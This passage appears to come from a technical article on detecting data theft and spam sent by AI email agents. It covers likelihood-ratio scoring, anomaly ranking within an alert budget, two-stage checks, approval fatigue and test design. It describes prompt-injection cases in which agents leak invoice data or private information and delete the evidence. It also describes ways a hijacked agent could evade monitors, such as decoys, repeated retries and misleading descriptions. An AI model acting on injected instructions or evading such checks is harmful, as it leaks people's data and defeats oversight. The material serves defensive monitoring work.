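At one minute per alert, a reviewer would need about 167 hours to check the first detector's alerts and 22 minutes to check the second's. Raising recall to 100% would find only two more harmful messages, so most of the practical gain comes from reducing false positives. The lateral phishing detector tested on 92 organisations had a false positive rate of just under four per million emails, but those emails were sent by people rather than AI agents.

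### Multiplying the evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a signal appears in harmful mail than in harmless mail:

likelihood ratio = P(signal | harmful) / P(signal | harmless)

A signal that appears in 90% of harmful messages and 1% of harmless ones has a likelihood ratio of 90. Multiplying the odds that a message is harmful by this ratio gives the new odds when the signal is present. With 20 harmful messages in a million, the starting odds are about 1 to 50,000. The signal raises them to about 1 to 556, a probability of 0.18%, which is the first detector's precision.

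One signal is therefore rarely enough, but several can be. The rates below are invented.

| Signal | In harmful mail | In harmless mail | Ratio | Probability of harm so far |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The user's request didn't call for an email | 90% | 1% | 90 | 0.18% |
| The text matches a protected record | 50% | 1% | 50 | 8.3% |
| The agent has never sent this type of attachment | 60% | 2% | 30 | 73% |

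If the signals are independent, a message with all three has odds of

(90 × 50 × 30) / 50,000 = 2.7 to 1

or about 73%. The absence of a signal counts too. A message without the first signal has its odds multiplied by (1 − 0.90)/(1 − 0.01), or about 0.1.

This multiplication works only if the signals are independent within harmful mail and within harmless mail. "New recipient" and "external recipient" are not. Suppose 90% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones go to new recipients, a ratio of 9. Suppose 90% of harmful messages and 30% of harmless ones go to external recipients, a ratio of 3. Multiplying gives 27. But if every new recipient is also external, the messages with both signals are exactly the messages to new recipients, so the combined ratio is still 9. The correct formula for signals A and B is

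ratio(A and B) = ratio(A) × P(B | A, harmful) / P(B | A, harmless)

and here the last fraction equals 1.

Legitimate events can also produce several signals at once. When a company takes on a supplier, its agent may write to a new address, quote a protected record and attach an unfamiliar type of file. The 73% would then be too high. It is safer to count how often the whole combination occurs in the organisation's past mail, or to treat closely related signals as one.

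### Ranking messages within an alert budget

Estimating likelihood ratios requires more known attacks than many organisations have. Ho, Sharma and colleagues (2017) faced this problem at a US national laboratory in *Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings*. They were looking for spearphishing emails (phishing aimed at particular people) that led employees to fake login pages. The laboratory had logs of about 370 million emails from nearly four years but knew of fewer than ten such attacks. A false positive rate of 0.1% would have produced 370,000 false alarms.

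Their solution, directed anomaly scoring, starts with the number of alerts that staff can handle. It needs no examples of attacks, but someone has to decide which direction is suspicious for each feature. If lower values are more suspicious, the score of an event E is

score(E) = |{E′ : E_i ≤ E′_i for every feature i}|

which is the number of other events that are no more suspicious than E on any feature. The detector raises alerts for the events with the highest scores, up to the budget. Applied to four invented messages from an agent, it works like this:

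| Message | Earlier emails to this recipient | Earlier emails with this type of attachment | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 40 | 1 |
| C | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 30 | 50 | 0 |

Message A ranks first because it is unusual in both respects. Correlated features distort the ranking less here than they would in a multiplication, and an exact duplicate of a feature wouldn't change the ranking. However, a theft can rank low if it looks normal on even one feature.

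Limited to ten alerts a day, the detector found 17 of 19 known campaigns. It caught six of the seven successful attacks in the laboratory's records, as well as two successful ones that nobody had noticed. Three standard anomaly detectors with the same limit found only three or four campaigns each, and the best of them would have needed 91 alerts a day to find 17. The 19 campaigns came from the laboratory's records and from earlier versions of the detector, so the count leaves out attacks that both missed.

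Most of the alerts were still false. The median was seven alerts a day, or roughly 500 for each campaign found over the 1,232 days of the test. This was workable because analysts could dismiss over 98% of them in about two seconds each, from the sender, subject and link alone. One analyst could clear a month's alerts in under 15 minutes.

An agent's mail may be harder to check, since a stolen contract can go out under the same subject line as a legitimate one. The detector scored only emails whose links someone had clicked, so it would have ignored an email with a stolen file and no link. With one month of logs instead of six, it missed another attack and the median rose to 18 alerts a day. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that several attacks on one day could use up the alert budget, and an attacker who controls an agent could do this deliberately by sending decoys.

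### Checking headers before text

*High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) describes BEC-Guard, a Barracuda product that detects outsiders posing as employees. It first checks an email's headers for signs of impersonation, such as an employee's name beside an address the employee doesn't normally use. If the headers look suspicious, it then examines the text and links for signs of fraud, such as an urgent request for a payment.

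| Checks used | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Headers only | 100% | 1 in 6,300 | 11.7% |
| Headers, then text and links | 96.9% | 1 in 5.3 million | 98.2% |

Cidon and colleagues found 4,221 attacks in about 200 million emails, or roughly one in 47,000. The header check has a likelihood ratio of about 6,300, which raises the odds that a flagged email is an attack to about 1 to 7.5, a precision of 11.7%. The other classifiers then process only the few flagged emails, such as those that employees sent from personal accounts. The researchers trained these classifiers on flagged emails, so the design doesn't assume that the two kinds of evidence are independent.

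The published figures for the full system are slightly inconsistent. At this attack rate, a precision of 98.2% implies about one false positive in 2.7 million emails, which is still very low. The header check's perfect recall is less impressive because the researchers found the attacks by searching for similar mismatches between names and addresses. They also trained and tested on random halves of mail from a single month.

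BEC-Guard's header check would not flag an agent that sends stolen data from its own account, because the name and address are both genuine. The system doesn't cover hijacked accounts either. Its developers trained it on more than 7,000 labelled attacks, which a company with a new email agent won't have. The method is better suited to mail that the agent receives. It might have flagged the person who posed as a team lead from an outside Gmail address and fooled Varonis' test agent.

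Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for a two-stage check on agents' actions, though the agents were writing software rather than handling email. A language model first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons at length about anything it flagged. The second stage cut the false positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of missed attempts from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft.

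A rate of 0.4% would still mean 4,000 false alarms in a million messages. Anthropic can tolerate that rate because a blocked agent usually tries another approach, and the software involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Retries are riskier for email because they give a hijacked agent more chances to find a version of the message that passes.

### Matching the response to the evidence

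How strong the evidence must be depends on what a mistake would cost. If c is the cost of stopping a harmless message and h is the cost of letting a harmful one through, stopping a message is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds

c / (c + h)

If a theft does 200 times as much harm as delaying a harmless email, holding an email is worthwhile when the probability of theft is above about 0.5%. Suspending the agent interrupts all its work, so the threshold is higher, at about 33% if the interruption does 100 times as much harm as one delay. In the example with three signals, one signal (0.18%) would justify only a log entry, two (8.3%) would justify holding the message, and all three (73%) would justify suspending the agent.

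Slowing the agent down is a useful middle step between logging a message and holding it, but mainly for spam. If an agent sends ten messages an hour instead of 500, bounces and complaints can arrive before most of the mail has left. A delay won't stop a single stolen file from being sent unless someone checks the message in the meantime.

The same evidence can also justify different responses to different messages. The 2026 paper *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* classifies actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Nobody can recall a delivered email, so the likely damage matters most. An email containing a customer database should be held on weaker evidence than one containing a meeting time.

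If nobody answers a request for confirmation, the message should stay on hold, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause. Suspension should also cover the key or login session that gives access to the mailbox, in case someone has hijacked the account.

### Asking a person outside the agent's channel

Like IdentityMailer's codes, a request for confirmation should go to an account or device that the agent can't control. The agent shouldn't write the request either, because a hijacked agent could describe a theft as a routine backup.

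Users are unlikely to notice the deception themselves. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with compromised agents in nine scenarios. In one, a malicious email made a mail agent reply with private information and then delete the evidence. Across all scenarios, 8.6% of participants who had seen a general disclaimer noticed anything unusual, compared with 20% of those who had a constant reminder and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted the task. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the benefit of stronger warnings is uncertain.

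The information in an approval request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's actions, half of which were unsafe. In one example, the user wants an outside auditor to get only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer has to know how the agent made the file to spot the leak.

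| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The tool call, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to their result | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more facts. The further gain from linking those facts is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Hossain and colleagues take the facts from a trusted record of the agent's actions and ignore the agent's own account. Approval should also apply only to the exact message the reviewer saw, so any later change to the recipients requires a new decision.

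### Approval fatigue

People pay less attention to requests as they see more of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it, with a rejection rate of about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

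Anthropic used this study to promote an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake couldn't harm their own files. But independent research describes the same habit. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that in 80 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files, the user had let the agent act without asking first.

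Reviewer fatigue reduces the recall of the whole system. If a detector holds 18 of 20 harmful emails and reviewers approve 55% of them, as they did with short descriptions, about eight emails are stopped. With linked evidence, about 14 would be stopped. If reviewers rejected 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment, two or three would be stopped. These rates come from different tasks, so they illustrate the problem but don't predict results for email.

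The best remedy is to ask users for approval less often. If an agent sends 40 emails a day and four go to new recipients, requiring approval only for first contacts would cut the daily requests from 40 to four. Users may also pay more attention to larger decisions, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. For a mailing to 500 people, one request that shows the text and the full recipient list would probably work better than 500 separate ones.

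Many products still depend heavily on users' attention. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that commercial agents often give users a choice between frequent permission requests and an automated reviewer they have little control over.

### How to test a combined detector

Test data should be more recent than training data. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters for detecting malicious Android apps, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. A well-known detector had an F1 score of 0.85 when they split the apps at random, but 0.47 when they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it on later ones. A random split lets a detector train on close variants of the attacks in the test. Hashmi and colleagues' predictions about email attacks also became much worse on later data.

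Kan and colleagues add that harmful and harmless examples should come from the same period. If a test combines prompt injections from 2025 with harmless emails from the Enron corpus, which are more than 20 years older, a detector could do well by recognising modern text.

The harmless examples should include messages that closely resemble attacks, such as a customer list that the user wanted to send to an accountant. Hossain and colleagues built their benchmark by pairing violations with harmless counterparts like this. Their monitor, which tracks where the agent's files came from, detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on the 120 harmless counterparts, a false positive rate of about 4%. Because these cases were unusually difficult, that rate doesn't show how often the monitor would flag everyday mail.

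Measuring the false-alarm rate in everyday use takes a very large sample. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than four false alarms per million harmless messages, a tester would need to run it on about 750,000 of them without a false alarm. The test should also include gaps in the logs. When Hossain and colleagues removed some of their monitor's records, the share it caught of violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86.2% to 63.8%.

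Evaluations should report results for spam and data theft separately. If a test contains 95 spam campaigns and five thefts, a detector that finds all the spam and none of the thefts has an overall recall of 95%. Counting campaigns instead of messages prevents one large mailing from dominating the result.

Recall also doesn't measure how quickly a detector works. Two detectors may both catch a spam run of 500 messages, one after ten messages and the other after 490. A spam test should report how many people received the mail before the detector stopped it. A theft test should report whether the alert came before the data left and, if not, how many more messages the thief received before someone suspended the account.
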